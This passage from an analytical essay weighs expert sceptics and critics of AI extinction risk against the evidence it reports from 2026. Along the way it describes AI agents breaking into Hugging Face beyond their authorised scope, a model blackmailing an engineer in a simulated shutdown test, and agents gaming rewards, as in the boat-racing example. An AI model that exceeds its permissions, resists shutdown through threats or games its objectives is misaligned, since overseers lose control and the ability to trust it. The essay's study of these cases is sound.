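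The published denials mostly concern other claims. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) granted that the risk was no longer hypothetical but advised clients that disclosures from two companies "do not establish an industry pattern", which is a point about how common the problem is. AISI's incident adds a third case, but with models from the same two companies. Anthropic's denial concerns whether its models had goals of their own. When Ng dismissed extinction fears as science fiction in September, he was disputing the claim in the last row of the table. No break-in could settle that claim, so he and OpenAI can both be right.

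People also disagree about how much credit Yudkowsky deserves. The events of 2026 strengthen Ngo's case for reading him, because the questions he raised have turned out to matter. But those events give little support to the probabilities that Garfinkel distrusted.

In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level in days, without studying human games. Yudkowsky wrote that this favoured his side of the debate with Hanson, who had stressed how much separate knowledge a mind must acquire. Hanson replied that mastering one game shows little about how many different abilities general intelligence requires. Later language models partly supported both views. They learned from enormous amounts of human writing, as Hanson would have expected, but they did so with a fairly simple method, which fits Yudkowsky's view.

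### A right forecast from a wrong model

Ptolemy's model put the Earth at the centre of the universe and still predicted the planets' positions well for centuries. This success did not show that the Earth was at the centre, because a model with the Sun at the centre could predict the same positions. Astronomers needed an observation that the two models predicted differently, and Galileo made one when he saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases.

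The cheating agents present a similar problem. Omohundro's theory predicts that a capable agent will find unintended ways to reach its goal. So does the more mundane theory that models learn whatever habits earn high scores in training. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each theory gave a 90% chance of something like the Hugging Face attack. The likelihood ratio between them would be 1, so the attack wouldn't favour either theory. It would still count heavily against anyone who had put the chance at 1%.

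Some details distinguish the theories better. The duller theory can explain why agents gave up their own tasks for strangers, because OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate. A machine that maximised a fixed goal of its own would have needed a reason to do that. If such behaviour had a 40% chance under the duller theory and a 10% chance under Omohundro's, it would favour the duller theory by 4 to 1.

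The choice between the theories matters because they make different predictions. If the misbehaviour comes from rationality itself, it should get worse as models become more capable, and training may only teach them to conceal it. If it comes from habits that training rewarded, better training could remove it, though careless training could make it worse. OpenAI now rewards its models for recognising a broken task and stopping. If they also stop in situations their training never covered, and when they have no sign that anyone is watching, that will be evidence against the older theory, which attributes the misbehaviour to rationality.

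## Sceptics with expert standing: LeCun, Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor

Some of the most accomplished people in AI have seen the evidence from 2026 and still don't expect anyone to lose control of AI. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. In an October interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said the recent incidents with rogue agents did not worry him either.

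Some expert sceptics doubt that present methods, mainly large language models, will lead to very capable AI, while others doubt that very capable AI would be hard to control. A person can hold one doubt without the other. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like human-level AI may already exist, but in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he put extinction by AI on a level with aliens landing tomorrow. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has a low opinion of language models but wants governments to regulate AI.

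| | Will present methods lead to very capable AI? | Would very capable AI be hard to control? |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | No | No, if engineers design it properly |
| Marcus | No | Perhaps; unreliable AI is already dangerous |
| Kaplan | They may have done so already | Very unlikely to threaten humanity |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Capabilities will keep rising, by whatever method | Not if people limit the power they give it |
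| Hinton and Bengio | Perhaps within years | Yes |

Doubt about present methods is the weaker comfort because, like the 2009 panel's doubts about timing, it only puts the danger off.

### LeCun on language models

LeCun's main complaint is that language models can't predict what their actions will do. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that, in an April lecture, he called them helpless in the physical world. He wants machines to have a "world model", which takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. He thinks text contains too little information for machines to learn this. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest language models were trained on.

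In talks in 2023 he also offered a short calculation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good. Then:

probability that an answer of n tokens is correct = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer is right about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. LeCun concluded that generating text one token at a time was doomed without a major redesign.

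The argument's weak point is its assumption that errors are permanent. If a model notices and repairs 99% of its errors, e falls to 0.001%, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about 90% of the time. Since late 2024, companies have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning in which they check their work and backtrack. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises another of LeCun's objections as the claim that language models use the same computation on every response and can't think for longer about hard problems. Reasoning models weaken this objection too, because they use more computation when they write more reasoning.

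### Safety as an engineering problem

Digital Watch reports that LeCun thinks human-level AI could arrive in five to ten years, though probably through other methods. At Brown he was more cautious, saying that researchers might at best be on a good path to it within five years. Since he doesn't rely on human-level AI being far away, most of his confidence about control has to come from how he expects engineers to build it.

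In the design he proposes, a machine would use its world model to predict the result of each possible plan and then carry out the plan with the lowest total cost:

total cost of a plan = cost of failing at the task + cost of breaking the guardrails

The guardrails are part of the calculation, so the machine can't bypass them. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes LeCun contrasting this safety "by design" with fine-tuning, the extra training that makes a language model less likely to give bad answers.

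This machine would be closer to Omohundro's ideal agent than any chatbot is. It would compare possible futures and choose the best one by a fixed standard, and someone would have to express each guardrail in terms of the machine's learned model of the world. Yudkowsky's question to Hibbard about smiling faces also applies, because a guardrail expressed that way may not match what its designer meant. Russell pressed LeCun on a related point in a 2019 Facebook exchange, using a coffee-fetching version of Omohundro's chess robot. LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. That is a fair reply to the coffee example, but it is less convincing about safeguards that contain a mistake nobody has noticed. Nobody can test whether the guardrails hold until someone builds a capable machine of this kind.

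Like Ng, LeCun compares AI to aircraft and expects engineers to make it safe gradually. At a press event in Seoul, reported by 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that AI advances step by step in many fields, so a superhuman machine can't suddenly appear and rule over people. He also said that fine-tuning could keep language models from giving dangerous answers, which is hard to reconcile with his preference for safety by design. In his view, present AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. The exception is revealing because AI research consists largely of those two fields, so an intelligence explosion would have to start there.

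LeCun's explanation of the Hugging Face attack is half right. He told Forlini that OpenAI's sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, were "leaky and horribly designed", and OpenAI's own account largely supports this. But he also said the agents did exactly what people had asked, although many of the agents had written that the attack was out of bounds. LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable". People who accept the modest claim can agree, since they are asking for them to be prevented. He had said at Brown that letting agents act when they can't predict the consequences "might be dangerous".

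In much of the rest of the Fortune interview, LeCun discusses the motives and mental state of the people he disagrees with, which doesn't bear on whether they are right. He also has an interest of his own, because investors have put more than $1 billion into his company, AMI Labs, to develop world models.

### Marcus, and two forecasting records

Marcus taught at New York University and sold an AI company to Uber. He has argued for decades that neural networks need the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. He signed the pause letter of March 2023, and two months later he testified to the US Senate alongside Altman and asked for safety reviews before companies release AI systems widely. He wrote that spring that AI can be dangerous without reaching human level, because an unreliable machine can do great harm if many people depend on it or criminals use it. His support for regulation is therefore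 weak evidence that advanced AI would escape control.

Both men have made predictions that anyone can check.

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | No language model will learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong; GPT-4 could answer such questions in March 2023 |
| LeCun, 2023 | Within five years nobody sensible will use models that write one token at a time | Open until 2028, but the leading chatbots still work this way |
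| LeCun, April 2026 | At best, researchers will be on a good path to human-level AI within five years | Open until 2031 |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Wrong about abilities; partly right about reliability |
| Marcus, 2022 | By 2029 AI will manage at most two of five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of faultless code | Open |
| Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4 will still invent facts, make foolish mistakes and fall short of human-level intelligence | Right |
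| Marcus, December 2022 | Nobody will be able to connect GPT-4's output reliably to other programs | Largely right at first, but companies now sell agents that depend on such connections |
| Marcus, March 2024 | By the end of the year there will be 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level, no huge advance and no cure for invented facts | Mostly right, though OpenAI's first reasoning model came out that September |

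Marcus has the better record, partly because he often predicts that a known flaw will persist. Such forecasts are useful to people about to buy the product, but almost every view of AI implies them, so they aren't evidence for his view over others. His broader claim that deep learning was hitting a wall has held up badly. He deserves some credit for his view that neural networks need help from other software. Chatbots now run programs to do arithmetic, and in 2024 Google DeepMind combined a language model with a rule-based geometry program to solve Olympiad problems. But the models that won gold a year later worked in ordinary language, without a rule-based program.

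LeCun's failed prediction about the table matters more than it may seem, because he used it to argue that a machine could never learn how the physical world works from text alone. We can't learn much about control from either man's record, but their mistakes are a reason not to feel safe merely because a sceptic says machines can't do something yet.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the most influential recent statement of the sceptical view. In it, Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, argue that AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades.

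Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from the process by which people and organisations change how they work. Electricity shows why this last process is slow. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors made hardly any difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners gained much from them only after rearranging their buildings around production lines and changing how they hired and trained workers. Development is also slower when mistakes can do harm. A program called AlphaZero taught itself board games in hours, because losing a game against itself did no harm, but self-driving cars had to improve on real roads, which took more than two decades.

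Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control depends on distinguishing capability from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They think disaster would happen in two steps, with a capable system first acquiring great power and people then losing control of it. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to ensure that a powerful machine would have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the machine from acquiring that power.

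They also think human limits matter less than chess suggests, because people can use AI themselves. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is easy to check, but the persuasion prediction is harder. They don't count small gifts to charity, which people often make willingly, so an AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers would not refute them. Researchers also can't ethically run an experiment that persuades people to do themselves serious harm.

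*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. The Hugging Face attack supports a more specific objection, that slow adoption elsewhere is little protection when AI companies are the first to use their own models. OpenAI's agents did not have to wait for any business to reorganise around them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had given the agents a great deal of power by running them on a badly sealed network, and that better limits would have held. That is plausible for those agents, but it is disputed whether limits would hold for much more capable ones.

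### How Narayanan and Kapoor answered 2026

In May the two replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economics but thought that cyber attacks and biological weapons might justify extraordinary government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they granted that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. But they still preferred building resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over restricting who may have powerful models. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and freely available models are only months behind the best, so restrictions delay access by a few months at most.

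They would spend that time and money on finding flaws in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids, and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that automated tools have been finding software flaws for years on a scale no person could match, and that defenders benefited because anyone could use the tools. They admit that the early internet had a painful period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that American governments have so far done little to build resilience.

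Their case for resilience is strongest when the threat is criminals misusing AI. Resilience also helps with loss of control, because a well-defended hospital is harder for a runaway agent to break into. It helps less against agents that are already inside the company that made them.

Narayanan has since qualified his argument in a July keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). He said the framework was correct unless there was a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep improving AI systems. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it.

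Two months later Narayanan responded in a Substack note to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. He argued that handing tasks to AI doesn't automate the whole process, and that automating it wouldn't necessarily speed up progress. Many software teams now use AI to write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, and it isn't clear that their users have better software. He expects people to keep doing the work that nobody can specify as a task, and he welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people chances to supervise. But he wrote that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could break human control, and that regulators would do better to target it than to limit computing power.

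This is a concession to the modest claim, though he probably wouldn't call it one. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that people could stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. He now names a way they could lose control and thinks the law should address it. He still disagrees with Amodei, largely about how near the loop is to closing.

### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

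In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers made a different case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema replying to the one-sentence statement on extinction. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible and ask how it could kill everyone. One species wipes out another, they write, by competing with it for resources, hunting or overconsuming it, or altering its environment. AI can't currently do any of these by itself. It depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent machine would presumably want to keep us alive.

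That would change only if machines ran the whole chain from mines to chip factories, or controlled weapons of mass destruction. Each step towards this would give people a chance to see the danger growing and intervene. Richards and colleagues think robots are developing too slowly for such an economy to arrive in the foreseeable future.

This is a good argument against sudden extinction, and it tells readers what to watch. But dependence on people only gives a hostile machine a reason to wait. The checkpoints also work only if people notice them and are willing to stop, and in 2026 companies took months to notice some of their own agents' break-ins. The essay also points out that plants probably helped to cause a mass extinction in the Devonian period by changing the atmosphere. This shows that superior intelligence isn't what makes a species deadly, but also that a species can destroy others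 without being intelligent or hostile.

Richards and colleagues compare AI to an asteroid strike, which societies sensibly treat as a low priority. But astronomers have found most of the large asteroids that come near the Earth and can calculate their paths. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI that way. Richards and colleagues support some research on it, so their disagreement is about how much effort the modest claim justifies. They object to making extinction a global priority because attention is limited and AI already harms people through surveillance, manipulation and biased decisions.

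### Do sceptics know the arguments?

People who worry about AI sometimes suspect that sceptical experts have never studied the case for worrying. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading AI conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, some of his professional contacts and safety researchers from the fellowship that funded his work. He received 111 responses, about two-thirds from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from safety researchers.

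He found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that had no goals of its own and that people could always switch off. Others expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's idea about shutdown and resources. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

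People who knew AI safety terms were less sceptical. One such term, "scalable oversight", refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who weren't. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

His figures support only a weak version of this. The strongest correlation he reports between knowing a term and holding one of the sceptical beliefs is 0.30, so familiarity with a term accounts for at most about 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in any of those beliefs. Familiarity with instrumental convergence hardly predicted whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The direction of cause is also unclear, because people who already worry about AI have more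 reason to read about it, and Field recruited safety researchers through a safety fellowship. He also gave each respondent a short text to read, and even the alarming texts barely changed anyone's opinions.

People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The safety researchers knew slightly less about machine learning than the other respondents, so a sceptic could make the same complaint about them.

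In a more informative pair of results, Field found that 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. At least 20% must have agreed with both statements, which makes them sceptics about the strong claim who accept something like the modest one.

### When prize-winners disagree

The test of standing works best when the most qualified people agree. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun share a prize for related work but disagree about almost everything that matters to the public. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Hinton sees a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Bengio was still warning of "huge dangers" in November, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Field describes LeCun's estimate as effectively zero. The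 three have known one another for decades and have heard each other's reasons, so they resemble Adam and Beatrice with their tree.

A layperson can get a rough answer by averaging the experts' estimates. Someone who trusts Hinton and LeCun equally, and puts Hinton's estimate at 15% and LeCun's at zero, gets 7.5%. Someone who gives LeCun nine times as much weight still gets 1.5%. To get below one in a thousand, a layperson would have to trust LeCun about 150 times as much as Hinton, and nothing in their credentials could justify that.

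This favours the modest claim, but averaging gives too much weight to alarming estimates. One eminent pessimist is enough to raise the average so far that almost any danger looks worth preparing for. Eminent people can be wrong, as Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes, was about large doses of vitamin C curing cancer.

The prize also recognises a different skill from the one at issue here. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio won it for making neural networks work. Nobody yet has a comparable record in controlling machines more intelligent than people, so on that subject the three have more standing than a layperson but much less than they have on how networks learn. Narayanan and Kapoor study how AI agents perform in practice, which may be just as relevant.

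Independence is a better guide here than rank. Three of the four people who wrote the Noema essay belong to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. They published their disagreement with him just after he had begun to warn about extinction, so they can't simply have been deferring to him. Their essay and Narayanan's note also name developments that would make the danger more serious: an economy that machines can run without people and a research process that improves AI without them. A layperson can watch for either one without first deciding which prize-winner to believe.

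## Investors, officials and social critics who present themselves as dissenters

LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly dispute what machines will do. Other critics focus at least as much on the people who worry about AI risk, and present themselves as resisting a powerful consensus. Some are investors or officials who want AI companies left alone. Others are scholars who want those companies restrained and think talk of extinction helps the companies escape scrutiny.

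### Andreessen's toaster

Marc Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, one of the first popular web browsers, and later became a venture capitalist. He knows a great deal about software and the companies that sell it, but he is not an AI researcher. He published his best-known essay on AI in June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. According to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023), he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

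In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) spends only a few paragraphs on whether AI could kill everyone. He calls the idea a "category error". He argues that animals evolved to fight for survival, but AI is mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control. He writes that it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

Andreessen's argument that AI doesn't want anything is a good answer to people who expect machines to wake up and hate us. It doesn't answer Omohundro, whose chess robot resists its operator without being alive. Andreessen also says that people control AI, which is the point in dispute. In his annotations to the essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs noticed that Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor and later insists that AI doesn't want anything. Andreessen could reply that a tutor can act compassionately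 without feeling compassion, but by the same reasoning a machine could also act destructively without feeling malice.

His argument was stronger when he asked what testable hypothesis the worriers had, and how anyone would know that danger was near. They had few good answers in 2023 but have better ones now, because the prediction that AI agents would act outside their authorised scope was testable and came true. Nobody can usefully test the prediction of extinction, so his objection still has some force against that claim.

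Most of Andreessen's case concerns motives. The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" in 1983 for the alliance behind laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists wanted the shops closed because they disapproved of drink, and bootleggers because they sold it illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out new competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the American banking reform of 2010, after which the biggest banks grew bigger.

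The "Baptists and bootleggers" theory is a respectable account of how legislators end up passing bad laws. It doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, since both groups can want a law against something that really is harmful, and Andreessen allows for cases in which "the Baptists are right". He then widens the second group to include almost everyone who works on the problem, writing that anyone who earns a salary or receives grants to "foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger". His own firm invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in keeping people calm about AI. The newsletter Disconnect pointed out that the firm had also been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency.

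Andreessen calls concern about AI an apocalypse cult. He takes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming event will transform society, and inserts AI terms in brackets. The definition also fits his own essay fairly well, because he writes that if machines took over all human labour the result would be "a material utopia". He grants that the cult has drawn in "actual industry experts", but treats their agreement as evidence of the cult's reach, where other people might see slight evidence of danger. By his reasoning, no number of experts could count against his view.

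Anthropic still faced the cult charge in November 2026, after it had sold shares to the public. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, describes the company's warnings as "sci-fi" and says it has no business lecturing others. One of his reasons is that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs of a simulated shutdown test, but that result, if it is evidence of anything, supports the warnings.

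### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks is an investor with a law degree who advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. He now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. His experience is in start-ups and politics rather than AI research, so he is better placed to judge how a rule would affect small companies than whether a model will obey its operators.

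His best-known attack was a reply to a published speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that the creatures are real. As evidence, the speech also cited a program that Clark and Amodei had described in 2016, which OpenAI was training to play a boat-racing game. The program could score more by driving its boat in circles through the same target than by finishing the race, so it did this indefinitely, hitting walls and setting the boat on fire.

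Sacks answered that Anthropic had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that companies bend the rules of their industry to their own advantage. He also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Even if they are true, these accusations don't change the fact that the boat went round in circles.

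Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks from May 2025, when he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" but thought people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence. It also reports his fear that Anthropic is training its models to see themselves as beings with moral status, free to reject human instructions, which he called "a recipe for Frankenstein". That is a worry about losing control, though he blames Anthropic for the danger, and it puts him closer to the modest claim than his attacks suggest.

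In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) answered the charge of regulatory capture. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had supported, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei added that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption, had tens of thousands of start-ups as customers, and would prefer a single federal standard.

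This answers the complaint about start-ups well, at least for that law. A rule can still give a subtler advantage to a company that already does what it requires. The charge is more plausible against later proposals. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a plan for government testing of models before release as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences. Waiting for tests would hurt a new company more than one with products already on sale.

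In September, after Amodei had called for a slower pace, Sacks proposed a test. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since they led the field and needed nobody's permission. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that they had only wanted favourable regulation. Sacks deserves credit for saying in advance what would count against them. OpenAI paused some of its training later that month and Anthropic delayed its next major model, so both companies at least partly passed.

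But Sacks had explained this result in advance too. In the same post, he said slowing down was good business, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to huge claims. He may be right that the companies' motives are mixed, in which case the test can't show whether they believe their own warnings, let alone whether the warnings are true. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that on CBS News he gave AI companies advice Yudkowsky would agree with: "If you can't control it, then don't do it."

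Sacks has faced similar accusations. tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv* relays critics' complaints about Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. While he was advising the White House, Craft put $22 million into a company that makes AI tools for government contractors, and the announcement mentioned his government role. Sacks said that he and the firm had sold most of their holdings in AI. Clark had claimed in his speech that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is just a tool. Such accusations let each man dismiss the other's view without examining any AI system. Investors also take different sides. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Hoffman, another wealthy technology investor, defended Anthropic against Sacks.

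### Critics who want the companies restrained

Timnit Gebru has a doctorate in computer vision and helped to show that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Émile Torres is a philosopher who studies the history of ideas about human extinction and once belonged to a movement they now criticise. Gebru and Torres's paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) makes one argument about AI and another about the people who build it.

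Gebru and Torres base their argument about AI on ordinary engineering. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task because they know what it should do and in what conditions. Artificial general intelligence, which its builders hope will do almost everything, has no such specification, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks. Many people who fear losing control of AI would accept both the reasoning and the advice.

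The other argument is about why anyone wants to build general AI. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that discriminatory attitudes persist among the people building general AI, and that these builders use the language of safety to avoid being held to account.

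This history is relevant to whether these people should have power over everyone else's future, but it can't establish whether a machine would escape control. Correlation is still a useful statistical idea even though Francis Galton, who introduced it, also coined the word "eugenics". James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, replying in 2023 to an earlier version of the argument, objected that it lumps together movements that disagree with each other. The movements disagree completely about AI, so knowing that someone belongs to the bundle doesn't even reveal whether they want to build general AI soon or stop it. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* describes how accelerationists, who want faster progress, deride cautious longtermists as "doomers", although both groups hope for a splendid future among the stars.

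Critics are particularly suspicious of longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future matter most. In the 2023 essay *AI Risks*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders warn that a dogmatic longtermist would sacrifice people alive today to prevent a prophesied extinction. A reader commented that many people now expect human-level AI within ten years, so one needn't care about the distant future to worry about AI. The arithmetic supports the reader. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction in their lifetimes would mean 80 million expected deaths without counting anyone unborn, though this calculation doesn't establish whether the chance is anything like 1%.

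Emily Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna is a sociologist who left Google for the research institute that Gebru founded. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "AI" is mainly a marketing term for a mixture of technologies, and that language models string words together without understanding them. Bender and Alexander Koller made the second point in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to impersonate one of the people. It manages small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

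Bender is an expert on this question, but her field is divided. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed about 480 language-technology researchers, who split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. The dispute matters less for controlling AI than it may seem. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage did not depend on whether they understood anything in Bender's sense.

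Bender and Hanna treat doom and hype as two versions of one sales pitch, because a machine that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. This is a good reason to distrust a company that advertises the dangers of its own product, but it doesn't explain why Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build the product, also warns of doom.

### Who claims to be persecuted

None of this amounts to the Galileo gambit, in which someone offers rejection or ridicule as evidence of being right. Andreessen's essay never mentions Galileo. He says that young engineers face "a wall of fear-mongering and doomerism" and calls them heroes, but he is complaining about their treatment, not using it as evidence that they are right. Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023) puts his phrase "thought police" beside his attack on "doomers", but in the essay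 the phrase refers to people who want to restrict what AI may say, which is a separate subject from extinction.

Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports Sacks's prediction that new rules will lead to "a surveillance and censorship state". He wasn't claiming that anyone had silenced him. His admirers come closer to the gambit. The article that praises him for seeing through Anthropic before the rest of the world says that few people in Silicon Valley, if any, had shown interest in his question, but Andreessen had raised it before a large audience two years earlier.

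Gebru has a stronger claim to have been silenced. She lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper she wrote with Bender and others about the risks of ever-larger language models. Schneier and Sanders say Google dismissed her for pointing out those risks, while Google said she had resigned. The episode should worry anyone who relies on company researchers to report dangers, but it is not evidence for the paper's claims about language models.

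People who worry about AI also cite past or present mockery. In April 2023 Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Time* that the public was behaving like the characters in *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians and television hosts laugh off two astronomers' warning about a comet. The comparison is convincing only to someone who already believes the danger from AI is real. Tegmark also cited a survey of AI researchers, so he wasn't relying on the mockery alone.

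That spring, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that people had mocked OpenAI for years after it announced it would work on general AI. Their mockery is evidence about how well they judged technical progress, but they were mocking an ambition rather than a warning. Clark offered a better credential when he recalled that he and Amodei had felt they were "seeing around a corner", and that Amodei kept being right. Others can check that track record, though it is a record of predicting how much AI would improve with more computing power.

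### Who is the establishment?

Sacks says two companies have a "duopoly" and want the government to write rules for everyone else. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* says Washington's AI policy is "in the hands of accelerationists". Both descriptions contain some truth.

The events of June 2026 show how hard it is to say who has more power. Freedom Bunker reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its most advanced models. Anthropic, which said it had about 90 minutes' warning, couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Sacks defended the administration, but five months later he was warning about a federal department with power over which models companies may release. By then senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block models it considered unsafe.

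| Possible establishment | Its position in late 2026 | Who can claim to dissent from it |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of the leading AI companies | Several want a slower pace | Andreessen and Sacks |
| The president and his advisers | Against slowing down | Amodei and Bengio |
| The Congress that meets in January | Democratic leaders plan more AI rules | Sacks |
| AI researchers who answer surveys | Median risk of 10%, with wide disagreement | Yudkowsky and LeCun |
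| Large technology investors | Divided | Anyone |
| Voters | Most expect AI to do more harm than good | Andreessen |

Almost anyone with an opinion about AI can find a powerful or numerous group that disagrees with them. Because they can choose which group to cite, their claim to be a dissenter loses most of its information. Suppose, with invented figures, that six groups each independently reject a true claim 30% of the time and a false one 70% of the time. If we choose one group beforehand and it rejects the claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely to be true should lower that to 30%.

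Now suppose the speaker may point to whichever group rejected the claim. The chance that at least one of the six did so is:

if the claim is true: 1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

if the claim is false: 1 − 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.999

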